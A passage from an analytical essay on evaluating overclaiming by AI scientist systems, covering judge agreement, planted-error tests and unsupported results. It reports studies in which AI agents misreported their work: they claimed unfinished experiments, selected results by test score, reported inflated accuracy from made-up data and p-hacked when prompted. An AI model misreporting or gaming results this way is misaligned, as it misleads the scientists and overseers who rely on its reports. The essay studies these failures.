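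Hedges can also be too cautious. After the randomised trial, "The drug may lower blood pressure" passes all three steps and is a reasonable inference, but it understates a fairly convincing result, and the evidence justifies dropping "may". A score for overclaiming shouldn't penalise the sentence, but an evaluator who wants to know whether an AI scientist is useful should count such cases. Otherwise, a system that hedges everything will look better than one that states its conclusions plainly and is usually right.

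Adding another hedge often won't fix a claim that fails the combined rule. Li writes that calibrating a claim to its evidence is "not merely cautious wording". An AI scientist can also narrow the claim to the cases the evidence covers, or collect more evidence. Narrowing won't help with "The drug may improve memory", because the trial has no evidence about memory in any group of patients. The AI scientist has to have the patients' memory tested or delete the sentence.

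## How often do AI systems overclaim, and do judges agree on it?

Overclaiming means stating a conclusion more strongly or broadly than the evidence allows. The Kosmos evaluation covered 19 interpretations by one system, too little to show how common overclaiming is among AI systems. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) counted overclaims on a much larger scale. In August 2026 they ran nine AI models on 178 requests from users of K-Dense Web, a commercial AI agent for scientific work, and had three language models grade the results.

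All of the authors work for K-Dense, the company that sells the agent. K-Dense made none of the nine models, and the models ran without the databases and scientific instructions that its product would have added. But the company has an interest in showing that models fall short without these additions. It also keeps the requests private, so nobody outside can repeat the test with a newer model.

### Overclaiming in 1,602 runs

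Brueckner and colleagues drew 200 user sessions at random and dropped 22 that at least one model refused. For each remaining session, each model got the user's first message and any attached files, then worked alone with a command line and web access. Every model tried every session once, for a total of 1,602 runs.

Three language-model judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8 Max and Grok 4.5) assessed each run without seeing the name of the model. They read the final answer and a log of the work, opened some of the output files, and chose any faults that applied from a list of 16. The most common fault was overclaiming, chosen in 31.4% of the 4,806 assessments, followed by missing files, in 22.6%.

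The overclaiming tag covers much more than faulty inference. It applies when the final answer "overstates quality, completeness, or certainty of what was done". A model that claims to have finished a slide presentation it never made qualifies for the tag, even though it hasn't drawn a bad conclusion from any result. When judges tagged a run for fabricated results, they also tagged it for overclaiming 94% of the time. In a conditional judgement, the judge would have to accept the invented number and assess only what the model concluded from it.

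Judges may not have tagged every faulty inference, because they could mark a run down for scientific accuracy instead. The share of runs with a faulty inference could be higher or lower than 31.4%.

The 31% figure also counts whole runs, while Kosmos's 42% failure rate counts single interpretations, so the two are not comparable. A system that rarely overclaims in any one interpretation could still overclaim in 31% of its runs. Suppose every report contains five interpretations, and each independently has a 7% chance of overclaiming. Then $1 - 0.93^5$, or 30%, of reports would contain at least one overclaim. At Kosmos's rate, about 93% would.

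The models differed widely. Judges tagged GPT-5.6 Sol on 6.4% of assessments, GPT-5.6 Luna on 9.7% and Gemini 3.6 Flash on 68.2%, with the other six between 27% and 44%. General ability doesn't explain these differences very well. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna scored similarly for overall quality (7.61 and 7.46 out of 10), but Claude Opus 5 got the tag more than three times as often.

A biased judge might explain some of it. GPT-5.6 Sol was both a contestant and a judge, and after adjustment for its general strictness, it scored its own work 0.83 points higher than the other judges did. It was also unusually hard on Claude Opus 5, giving it 6.40 when the other two judges gave 8.15 and 8.29. Brueckner and colleagues don't break the tags down by judge, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have assigned a large share of the tags on its rivals. But one biased judge can't account for the tags on Gemini 3.6 Flash,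 because even if one judge had tagged every run by that model, the other two would still have tagged 52% of them on average.

### How far the three judges agreed

In 54.4% of the runs, at least one of the three judges tagged overclaiming, but all three did so in only 12.9%. The table compares these shares with what chance would produce. If each judge independently tagged 31.4% of runs, the share with at least one tag would be $1 - (1 - 0.314)^3$, or 68%, and the share with three would be $0.314^3$, or 3%. The last column gives a fairer baseline, which assumes that the judges know how often each model overclaims but tag that model's runs at random.

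| Judges who tagged the run | Observed | Chance, one rate for all models | Chance, each model's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 54.4% | 68% | 62% |
| At least two | 26.9% | 23% | 26% |
| All three | 12.9% | 3% | 6% |

The judges agreed only modestly, but more often than chance would predict, so they were evidently responding to something in the runs. A second judge tagged a run about 56% of the time when the first had tagged it, and about 20% of the time when the first had not. These figures imply a kappa of roughly 0.36, or about 0.26 among runs by the same model. Yank and colleagues' two human coders reached 0.60 on the conclusions of drug meta-analyses, though they had an easier question.

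The headline figure is thus 54%, 27% or 13%, depending on how many judges have to agree. The judges also had to decide whether each run would fully satisfy the user, and their verdicts on that question show a problem with using a majority vote. They split on 35% of the runs. In 335 cases there were two yes verdicts and one no, and the no came from GPT-5.6 Sol in 311 of them. The majority vote therefore mostly overruled the strictest judge, and nobody knows whether that was correct, because no human scored any of the runs.

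The judges agreed on which models were better. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all judges give the same ranking, was 0.955 across the nine models. But the judges disagreed about how good the work was, especially on scientific accuracy. Two judges' scores for the same run differed by 1.47 points on average for accuracy, compared with 0.59 for communication. A panel like this can therefore help compare systems, but it doesn't establish how often any of them overclaims.

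### Why experts disagree

Human experts disagree too, though Mitchener and colleagues don't report how often their experts did. Research on everyday inferences shows that only some disagreement comes from mistakes, so averaging the judgments of more experts would not remove all of it.

For *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed crowd workers pairs of short sentences and asked how likely the second was to be true if the first was. They collected 50 ratings per pair and, after removing unreliable ones, had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. If disagreement were only noise, the ratings for a pair should scatter around a single value. To test this, they fitted a single bell curve and a mixture of several to some of the ratings, then checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back.

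Most pairs showed a consensus, but about 20% had a substantial second cluster of answers. In one case people disagreed about whether "swatting" something has to be forceful, and in another about whether something is true if a person "confessed that" it was. Collecting more ratings wouldn't resolve these disagreements, since it would only measure the two clusters more precisely.

More context didn't reduce disagreement either. In a further experiment, the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 when people saw single words to 0.41 with sentences and 0.56 with a full paragraph. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this result exploratory, because longer texts also require more effort from raters. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that a longer summary of results would make experts agree more.

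If experts were divided in this way on a fifth of Kosmos's 19 interpretations, or about four, its score could change by 21 percentage points depending on who judged them. This is only an illustration, because scientists following a rubric may agree more than crowd workers given deliberately brief instructions, or they may have more to disagree about.

A later study, *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022), sorts the causes of disagreement into uncertainty about what a sentence means, gaps in the instructions, and the behaviour of the rater. Each cause also applies to judging the claim that betaine and carnosine showed a "temperature-dependent metabolic program".

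| Cause | Possible disagreement about the betaine claim | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the sentence | Does "program" mean that cells regulate the two molecules together, or only that both rise in the cold? | Clearer wording from the AI scientist, or a verdict on each reading |
| Gaps in the instructions | May the expert rely on another interpretation in the same report? | A better rubric |
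| Behaviour of the rater | One expert overlooks the mice kept warm | A second expert |

Only the last of these is an error by the expert. *X-PARADE* (2023), a study of whether one paragraph contains the information in another, includes a less clear-cut case. A Spanish text explained that hares fight only in the mating season. Some annotators thought a reader could infer that the hare "changes its behavior in spring", while others treated this as new information. The answer depends on whether a reader may assume that hares mate in spring. A judge of interpretations similarly has to decide how much knowledge of biology to assume.

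Some disagreement can't be excused this way. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes a task on which people disagreed because they found it hard to imagine a different scenario, and usually only one answer was correct. An expert makes the same kind of mistake if she accepts the blood-pressure drug's effect in the self-chosen trial because she never considered that healthier habits might explain it. She would probably change her verdict if a colleague mentioned that possibility. Evaluators could separate such mistakes from disagreement about the claim itself by having experts record independent verdicts, exchange reasons and judge again. Any disagreement that remains is more likely to be about the claim, and the evaluators should report it as a split.

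### Two automated methods and their human checks

Judging an inference requires first finding the results that bear on it. In *Can AI Validate Science?*, Javaji, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can do this. Their benchmark, CLAIM-BENCH, consists of 100 AI research papers in which four PhD students marked the claims and linked each to its evidence. Six models then tried to find the same passages. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the marked passages and adds few others.

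To check the human labels, a different set of annotators marked 30 of the papers again. This makes a rough comparison possible:

| Passages to find | F1 between people | F1 of the best model against people |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Evidence | 0.66 | 0.47 |

The models agreed with people less than people agreed with each other, but people also disagreed a lot. The kappa between human annotators was 0.66 for claims and only 0.30 for evidence. Javaji and colleagues point out that several passages can support the same claim, so two annotators may choose different ones and both be right. This also makes the models look a little worse than they are. GPT-4 Turbo found 69% of the evidence people had marked, but only 34% of the passages it chose were marked, and some of the rest may have been relevant.

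The models are now old, and the scores don't measure how well they judge inferences. Javaji and colleagues asked the models whether the evidence justified each conclusion, but graded only whether the models had found the right passages. The human figures are more useful here, because if two careful readers choose different evidence for the same claim, they would also prepare different summaries for an expert to judge. Some disagreement between experts could therefore begin before they see the claim. Measuring it would require two people to prepare the given context independently.

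*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured something closer to overclaiming. It took 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers and had eight language models collect the evidence for each claim from the rest of the paper. The models then scored how far the claim's wording exceeded that evidence, from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), once using the paper alone and again with each of its peer reviews. The average of these scores was the reference score for each claim in the test set.

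They also trained smaller models to predict the scores. The best was a version of Qwen3-VL-8B, whose agreement with the reference scores, measured by the concordance correlation coefficient, rose from 0.32 to 0.58 after training. A coefficient of 1 would mean the two sets of scores were identical. But the reference scores came from language models, so this mainly shows that one model can learn to imitate a panel of others. The peer reviews added some human opinion, but they changed the average score by only 0.028.

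In a small check against people, two PhD-level raters each scored 30 claims with their evidence. Their ratings agreed with the automatic scores at 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, which is respectable for such a subjective question. This figure doesn't measure how well the two raters agreed with each other. James and colleagues had also kept only papers whose reviewers all gave the same overall score. This probably made the labels more reliable, but it may have removed many of the papers on which experts would disagree.

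A case study reworded a claim from one paper while keeping the evidence the same. A version that began "We formally prove" scored 0.85, because the paper contained experiments but no formal proof. A version that called the observed effect "one of several dynamics" scored 0.1. The ordering is sensible, but a model could produce it without looking at the evidence, by learning that "prove" is a risky word and "suggest" a safe one. Ruling this out requires changing the evidence while keeping the claim the same.

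### Testing a judge with planted cases

*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) proposes testing an AI judge the way a chemist tests an instrument, by giving it samples with known answers. In a pilot, Lavinda gave ChatGPT six versions of the results of a student experiment that makes adipic acid, one correct and five with a planted error.

When Lavinda simply asked for an evaluation, the model caught three of the five errors. One it missed was a starting volume of 2.75 litres instead of 2.75 millilitres. The model calculated a plausible yield of 51.2% from this absurd quantity and praised the product's purity. Lavinda then told it that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, and it caught all five errors.

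But the model had also become suspicious of the correct version. Although it kept the right yield, on a further check it called the melting point "almost too good". A test with only bad cases would not have shown this, and would give a perfect score to a judge that objected to everything. A judge can also detect a fault and still misjudge its effect on the result. In the version with the planted litres, the model spotted the wrong unit but still gave the yield as 51.2%, when the correct figure was about 55.5%.

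The pilot is too small to measure how well ChatGPT detects planted errors. Lavinda ran each version once and scored the answers herself, knowing where the errors were. Detecting three out of five is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 23% to 88%. Also, most of the planted errors were in the data, which we take as correct when judging whether a conclusion follows from the reported results. The closest to a bad inference was in a version that called the product "pure" although it melted about 18 °C too low.

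The same idea would work for interpretations if evaluators planted the errors in the step from result to claim. The table shows four pairs based on the blood-pressure trial.

| What changes | Good inference | Bad inference |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the trial | Patients got the drug at random. "The drug lowers blood pressure." | Patients chose the drug themselves. "The drug lowers blood pressure." |
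| Precision of the result | The 95% interval runs from 0.5 mmHg lower to 0.5 higher. "The drug has little or no effect." | The interval runs from 10 mmHg lower to 2 higher. "The drug has little or no effect." |
| Scope of the claim | "The drug lowers blood pressure in people like these." | "The drug lowers blood pressure in children." |
| Mechanism in the claim | "The drug lowers blood pressure." | "The drug lowers blood pressure by relaxing the arteries." |

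In the pairs on design and precision, both versions make the same claim word for word, so a judge who responds only to wording can't get both right. In the pairs on scope and mechanism, the results stay the same and the claim changes, to test whether the judge notices when it claims more than the results support.

The test cases should be new, because *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) warns that models may have seen published papers in training, which lets them retrieve an answer instead of evaluating the work. Several experts should also classify every case independently before the test. If they disagree, the case is still useful as an example of a contested inference, on which a judge should express doubt.

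### Turning a judge's verdicts into a rate

A planted test produces two numbers: the share of bad inferences that the judge rejects, $s$, and the share of good inferences that it wrongly rejects, $f$. If a fraction $b$ of a system's interpretations are really bad, the judge will reject a fraction

$$r = s\,b + f\,(1 - b), \quad \text{so} \quad b = \frac{r - f}{s - f}$$

If a judge rejects 31.4% of an AI scientist's interpretations and catches 80% of the bad ones, the true rate of bad interpretations depends heavily on how often the judge rejects good ones.

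| Good inferences wrongly rejected | Interpretations that are really bad |
|---|---|
| 5% | 35% |
| 15% | 25% |
| 30% | 3% |

Without a planted test or a check by experts, the same raw figure could mean that a third of the interpretations are bad or that hardly any are.

The correction works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. Planted errors are often easier, because whoever plants one has to be sure it is an error. When they are, the judge seems to catch more bad inferences than it does, and the corrected rate is too low. The test also needs plenty of cases. If a judge catches 18 of 20 planted errors, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 70% to 97%, while catching 90 of 100 narrows the range to 83% to 94%.

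Human judges also need an agreement figure, but the raw percentage can overstate their consistency because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose a second expert had judged Kosmos's 19 interpretations, also passed 11 of them, and agreed with the original verdict on 15, or 79%. Two experts who each passed 11 at random would agree 51% of the time, so kappa is only $(0.79 - 0.51)/(1 - 0.51)$, or about 0.57. Evaluators should publish both the percentage and kappa separately for each type of statement, because agreement on data analysis is little evidence of agreement on interpretation.

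### Can language models replace the experts?

The main argument for replacing experts is scale. The judging in K-Bench cost $997, or about 21 cents per assessment, which is less than any scientist would accept to open the files and assess a research report. Conferences already struggle to find enough reviewers. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* reports that ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, received 19,814 submissions and needed about 80,000 reviews.

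Experts are also an imperfect standard, and a model may predict their opinions better than they predict each other's. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated hypotheses that language models had generated from questions in the scientists' own papers. A fairly small model trained on these ratings beat leading judge models by up to 27%, and it agreed with the scientists more than reviewers agreed with each other.

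The same study gives a good reason not to use an ordinary language model as the judge. Such models gave most hypotheses moderately high ratings and seldom rejected weak ones. That would be a serious fault in a judge of overclaiming, which mainly needs to reject unsupported conclusions. The specially trained model did better, but only because thousands of scientists had supplied ratings. Bao and colleagues studied hypotheses, which need only be promising, so a model that rates them accurately may still be poor at deciding whether a conclusion follows from the results.

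Another objection is that language models are too similar to one another. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) argues that disagreement among diverse experts is an important feature of peer review, and finds that AI reviewers lack this diversity. If three models share a blind spot, their unanimous verdict is little better evidence than a single model's verdict. The problem is worse when the AI scientist is built on a similar model, because the judge will probably accept the assumptions the AI scientist made. Human experts share blind spots too, but they are less likely to share them with the AI scientist.

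The objections are strong enough to rule out fully replacing experts for now. James and colleagues take a similar view of their own tool, saying that a high overstatement score should prompt a person to look more closely and should never be the basis for rejecting a paper. But this doesn't mean experts have to read everything.

Suppose an AI scientist has produced 1,000 interpretations and a language-model judge rejects 314 of them. Experts could check a random 50 of the rejected ones and a random 50 of the rest. If they find that 35 of the rejected sample and 5 of the accepted sample are really bad, the estimated failure rate is

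$$0.314 \times \frac{35}{50} + 0.686 \times \frac{5}{50} = 0.29$$

This takes 100 expert verdicts instead of 1,000 and doesn't depend on planted errors being realistic. Checking the accepted sample is essential because the judge in this example missed about 69 bad interpretations, and experts who checked only the rejected interpretations would not have found them.

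## What can this kind of judgement not detect?

Expert checks show how often a judge gets an inference wrong. But even a judge who made no such errors would pass some conclusions that nobody should believe, because she sees only the reported results and assumes they are correct. Those results may be false, or the AI scientist may have picked them from many others. It may also have written the conclusion from memory or ignored evidence against it.

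### False results

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often AI-written papers misreport their own work. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-up studies to their own papers. Nine AI agents attempted all 15 and submitted papers with their code and logs. A language-model judge, GPT-6 Astra, then compared the papers with the code and logs.

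Of the 135 papers, 114 failed this integrity check, many of them for several reasons at once:

| Problem | Papers |
|---|---|
| The paper and its code don't match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent never completed | 68 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |

Of these problems, a conditional judgement is designed to find only the one in the last row. The other 93 failing papers were not flagged for it, so a judge who assumed their results were correct would have had little chance of noticing what was wrong. Their inferences may still have been poor. Using separate criteria, GPT-6 Astra found the analysis or explanation inadequate in 104 papers.

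One of the agents, Claude Fable 5, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its code scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, but the program took its list of runs from the same faulty schedule. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started. A judge who read that report would have no reason to ask about the missing four.

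The figure of 114 depends on the grader. A paper failed if it missed a single criterion. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, and twice as many passed.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. For example, one paper gave 0.1000 as the result for one method. That value occurred 24 times in the agent's files, and the closest match was a configuration setting.

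Misattributed numbers are especially hard for a judge to spot because they tend to look plausible. Suppose the AI scientist in the blood-pressure trial reports the difference measured after four weeks as the difference after twelve. The number would not look odd in a report on such a trial. Searching the files for it doesn't help much either, since such a search accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' data.

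A result can also be false in that it is no better than chance. In a November 2025 audit of Kosmos in radiation biology, Nusrat and Nusrat compared the genes Kosmos had singled out with thousands of random genes, or sets of genes, from the same data. If Kosmos's genes really predict how cells or patients respond to radiation, they should do better than most random ones.

| Kosmos's claim | What the audit found | Random genes or sets that did at least as well |
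|---|---|---|
| Cell lines with more active DNA-damage genes respond more strongly to radiation through the protein p53 | A correlation of −0.40 across four cell lines | 75.6% |
| The gene *OGT* predicts how strongly radiation represses one group of genes | A correlation of 0.23 across 16 cell lines | 34.1% |
| The gene *CDO1* predicts how strongly radiation activates another group | A correlation of 0.70 across the same 16 | 0.39% |
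| Twelve genes predict whether prostate cancer returns after radiotherapy | A concordance index of 0.613, where 0.5 is guessing, and a hazard ratio of 2.46 | 1.7% on the index, 37% on the ratio |

Nusrat and Nusrat count one well-supported discovery (*CDO1*), one uncertain result (the twelve genes) and one false result (the DNA-damage genes). They don't count *OGT* separately, though it failed too.

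The correlation for the DNA-damage genes was slightly negative, while the claim implies a positive one. If the context had simply stated that the two were linked, a judge would have had to accept it unless the context also gave the number of cell lines. With four lines, two rankings will match perfectly or be perfectly reversed one time in 12 by chance.

In the subtler case of the twelve prostate genes, patients with higher scores did relapse sooner (p = 0.007), and a judge would be right to pass that claim. But more than a third of random gene sets produced a hazard ratio at least as large. The hazard ratio is an imperfect basis for comparison because it depends on how widely each set's scores vary, and the twelve genes did beat most random sets on the concordance index. Still, a judge asked whether these particular genes matter would need to know how random sets perform, which she can't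 learn from the reported p-value.

### Selected results

Even the success with *CDO1* is uncertain, because 39 of 10,000 random genes correlated with the radiation response at least as strongly. If Kosmos found *CDO1* by searching thousands of genes for a strong correlation, it was bound to find one like this. The audit can't rule that out, because it used the same 16 cell lines that Kosmos had analysed.

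An AI scientist can mislead a judge with numbers that are all correct by choosing which ones to report. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu showed how far such choices can shift a conclusion in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (February 2026). They gave AI analysts three datasets, each with a hypothesis to test and a fixed quantity to estimate, and varied only the AI model and the attitude assigned by the prompt. They told the most sceptical analysts that the hypothesis was probably false, and openly encouraged the most eager to p-hack, which means trying different analyses until one gives the desired answer.

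A language model audited all 4,946 analyses and passed 3,303 as valid. Among those, the share that supported the hypothesis still differed between the most sceptical and the most eager analysts by 34 percentage points on a question about television news and political views, and by 66 points on whether AI assistance slows programmers down.

The eager analysts reached their results through choices that are each defensible. They removed outliers more often in the programming data, and in the television data they tended to leave out the weights that correct for how the survey chose its participants. The audit removed the more blatant cases, rejecting 57% of the most eager analysts' work and 21% of the most sceptical analysts' work. An AI scientist that nobody has told to p-hack would probably skew its analysis less. But a judge who received one of the reports that passed the audit would see a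 valid analysis whose result supported its conclusion, and would have to pass it.

Training in statistics doesn't solve the problem. For *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with PhD-level statistical training read 40 analyses by AI agents that had reached opposing conclusions on four questions. The reviewers didn't know that an AI had written the analyses, and they judged analyses on both sides to be free of major methodological errors. But they often disagreed with each other (their agreement was only 0.30 on a kappa-like scale), so their approval doesn't prove that the analyses were sound.

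Some fields leave less room for selection. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, 2026), AI agents looked for defensible alternatives to the analyses in 20 published papers based on a US cancer registry. The agents flagged 55 (9.5%) of the 579 findings they had fully reproduced as open to a major change. An expert examined ten of the flagged analyses and dismissed nine, leaving one for further review.

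Bertran and colleagues told their analysts which result to hope for. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, instead examined whether AI scientists select results without being told to. Machine-learning researchers hold back part of their data as a test set and use it only once, at the end. If they use test scores to choose among several methods, the best method's score is partly due to luck.

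Luo and colleagues studied two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They took the part of each system that chooses between experiments and gave it five candidates, ranked by how well they had done before the test. At first the test scores followed the same ranking. The researchers then reversed the test scores and changed nothing else, so a system that didn't use those scores would have chosen as before.

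| Experiment chosen | Test scores | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best before the test | Original | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| Best before the test | Reversed | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Worst before the test | Original | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Worst before the test | Reversed | 10.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems clearly chose candidates by test score. The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the best test score about half the time even when that candidate was the worst on every other measure.

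The same researchers also built datasets and deliberately mislabelled a fifth of the test examples, so that no method could legitimately score much above 80%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in two of its runs on them. It had used only part of the data or made up a dataset, and it sometimes left this out of its papers.

Luo and colleagues then asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to detect such faults in a set of projects, half of which had them. It was right 51% of the time when it could read only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it could also read the logs and code. For selective reporting, its accuracy rose from 53.5% to 70%. Gemini 2.5 Flash is now old, and a better model might pick up more hints from the paper, but no reader can find an experiment that the paper leaves out.

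### Conclusions that don't come from the data

Suppose the AI scientist concludes from the randomised trial that the drug lowers blood pressure, but it has read about similar drugs and would have written the same conclusion whatever the trial found. A judge passes the claim because the results support it.

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (October 2026), Zhang and Li tested for this by changing the data. They used 18 multiple-choice questions about datasets that record gene activity cell by cell. For each question, they prepared versions of the data in which the evidence for the right answer was intact, missing or reversed, and confirmed each change with a statistic chosen in advance. The table shows what the equivalent changes would be in the blood-pressure trial.

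| Evidence | Change to the trial data | What an AI scientist that follows the data should do |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Shuffle and rename the patients | Give the same answer |
| Missing | Delete the control group | Change its answer, or say that the data can't settle the question |
| Reversed | Swap the two groups' readings | Conclude that the drug raises blood pressure |

Agents built on three Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. When Zhang and Li counted a correct answer only if the agent also reacted to missing evidence and followed reversed evidence, the score was 41%.

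In one run, an agent had to choose the gene that identifies the cells that line blood vessels. The textbook answer is *PECAM1*, which Zhang and Li had deleted from the data. The agent noticed that the gene was missing but still chose it, as "the only option left", and got full marks.

The multiple-choice format makes this easier, because an agent can rule out the other options without any evidence for the right one. Most of the agents that kept the old answer when the data were reversed never mentioned a conflict. A scientist whose data contradict a textbook may reasonably suspect that the samples were mislabelled, but she would say so. The agents were also able to read the data. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%, which suggests that the agents' prior knowledge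 had been interfering.

Nobody can tell from a single report whether its conclusion came from the data, even with a complete record of how the agent produced it. Zhang and Li prove this by imagining two agents that behave identically on one dataset, down to the last line of code. One would change its conclusion if the data changed, and the other wouldn't. Their reports and records are the same, so every judge must give them the same verdict. Reading the logs helps to expose selected results, but to find out whether the conclusion depends on the data, somebody has to run the system again on different data.

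If the results support a conclusion, I think it doesn't matter for that conclusion where it came from. It matters a lot for the next one, though, because the most valuable findings often contradict what everybody believes, and an AI scientist that answers from memory will miss them. A judge could object if the report at least included the contrary result. But when the evidence was missing, Claude said in only 35% of runs that the data couldn't decide the question, and it still gave the old answer in 84% of those.

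Zhang and Li found that two language-model judges tended to favour runs that ignored the data. They showed each judge the question, the original answer key and a condensed record of each agent's work on the reversed data. They then compared runs that had followed the data with runs that had ignored them. With an impartial judge, the run that followed the data would come out ahead half the time. It did so about 12% of the time with Claude Opus 5.5 and about 10% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

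This is less damning than it looks, because the judges were grading against an answer key that was no longer correct. When Zhang and Li told them to grade whether the answer followed from the data, the figure rose above 70%. A judge of interpretations has no answer key to mislead her, but her own knowledge can have the same effect. If she already knows that *PECAM1* marks these cells, she may accept the claim without checking whether the reported results support it.

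### Evidence that the AI scientist ignored

An AI scientist may also ignore evidence it has found against its conclusion. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents reason in eight kinds of scientific task, such as working out a hidden electrical circuit or identifying the metals dissolved in a liquid. A language model labelled each step in a sample of the agents' records with categories such as hypothesis, test or evidence, and its labels closely matched those of human experts.

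In 68% of the records, the agent obtained a result and went on without using it. Only 26% of the records show the agent revising a belief because the evidence had refuted it.

These figures don't mean that two thirds of the conclusions were wrong. A single unused result may be harmless, and the rate was highest (82%) in routine work such as setting up a simulation, which often involves no hypothesis. It was 60% in tasks that required testing hypotheses. An agent whose first guess is correct also has nothing to revise. More worryingly, in 63% of the records from the hypothesis-testing tasks, the agent stated a hypothesis that it never tested. The models in the study (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) are well behind the current ones, which may do better.

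Ríos-García and colleagues argue that evaluating only the outcome can't detect these failures. Whether a conditional judgement can detect them depends on what the report includes. If the ignored result is in the report, a careful judge can use it, as with the Gemini agent whose rule about electrons contradicted its own table. If the agent left it out, the judge is in the same position as with a selected result. The second case is probably more common, since an agent that disregards a finding while it works is unlikely to mention it later.

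### How the errors combine

For a conclusion to be well founded, the results behind it must be correct and the inference from them reasonable. In the Kosmos evaluation, 85.5% of data-analysis statements and 57.9% of interpretations passed. If the two kinds of error are independent, the probability that a conclusion resting on $n$ results is right in both respects is

$$0.855^n \times 0.579$$

| Results the conclusion rests on | Right in both respects, if errors are independent | Possible range if they aren't |
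|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 43% to 58% |
| 2 | 42% | 29% to 58% |
| 3 | 36% | 14% to 58% |

The last column does not assume that errors are independent. The top of each range applies if results are wrong only where the inference is also bad, and the bottom applies if no two errors affect the same conclusion. For a conclusion based on one result, assuming independence hardly changes the estimate. The small number of statements matters more, because allowing for it turns the 50% into a range of roughly 30% to 66%.

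The calculation also assumes that the conclusion depends on all of its results. Kosmos's claim about salvage depended on both a fall in precursors and a rise in finished nucleotides, so an error in either would have undermined it. If three experiments each support a conclusion on their own, each one makes the conclusion more likely to be correct.

### Why report both scores?

The best reason to score inference separately, even if half of a system's conclusions fail in one way or the other, is that separate scores show where the system fails. Imagine two AI scientists. One gets 95% of its results right, but only 53% of its inferences are reasonable. For the other, these figures are reversed. On the same assumptions, each gets both the result and the inference right about half the time, so a combined score would rate them equal. Yet a scientist could use the first system's results and draw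 her own conclusions from them, while she couldn't safely use anything from the second until somebody had fixed its analysis.

I find this convincing as a reason to report both scores, but not as a reason to leave out the combined one. Evaluators could measure the combined score directly by having experts check both the inference and the results behind each interpretation. The Kosmos evaluation tested results and inferences on different statements, so the 50% is only an estimate.

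Nor do the two scores cover everything. An expert who reruns a reported analysis can catch a false result, but she will reproduce a selected one exactly. The other problems need other checks:

| Problem | What could expose it |
|---|---|
| False result | Rerunning the analysis, or tracing the number to the run it came from |
| Selected result | A log of every analysis the system tried |
| Conclusion not drawn from the data | Running the system again on changed data |
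| Ignored evidence | A log of everything the system found |

Liu and colleagues' October 2026 study of 20 cancer papers is a test of whether separating the two kinds of error is useful in practice. They gave two AI agents the papers' research questions without the published findings, and each agent analysed the data and wrote reports. GPT-5.6 Sol then compared the reports with the papers, under instructions to separate empirical differences from interpretive ones. It found no contradiction in the central conclusions of the 39 reports that could be compared, though three reports contradicted a paper on a lesser point.

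This result favours the agents, but it provides little evidence about separate scores, because there was no central disagreement to classify. The test was also easy. Half of the papers were the most cited ones that met the study's criteria, so the agents may have already known the conclusions, as Zhang and Li's agents often did. GPT-5.6 Sol had also written half of the reports it was judging.

The expert's review of the flagged analyses is more informative, because the disagreements there had different sources. One paper reported that deaths from bone cancer had not fallen significantly since the 1990s. An AI agent defined the disease differently, which added 3,974 patients, and found a significant fall. This disagreement was about the results, and the expert resolved it by consulting the registry's manuals, which suggested that the paper's definition was better.

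Another paper found no significant excess of other cancers among women with a rare breast tumour and concluded that there was no excess. The AI agent objected that the confidence intervals still allowed for an increased risk. Nobody disputed the numbers, and a judge could have raised the objection from the paper alone. The expert agreed that finding no significant excess is different from showing there is none, but thought the paper's caveats largely covered this.

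The one case that the expert left open involved both kinds of problem. A paper on melanoma of the head and neck attributed a rise in cases mainly to tumours in the nasal cavity, after testing the trends for nasal and other tumours separately. A judge could object to this inference as weak without seeing the data, because one trend can be significant and the other not even when the two don't differ significantly. When the AI agent compared the trends directly, it found no significant difference (p = 0.46). But the data were noisy and the statistical model may have fitted them poorly, so the expert wanted a statistician to check the new analysis before deciding whether the paper's conclusion was wrong.
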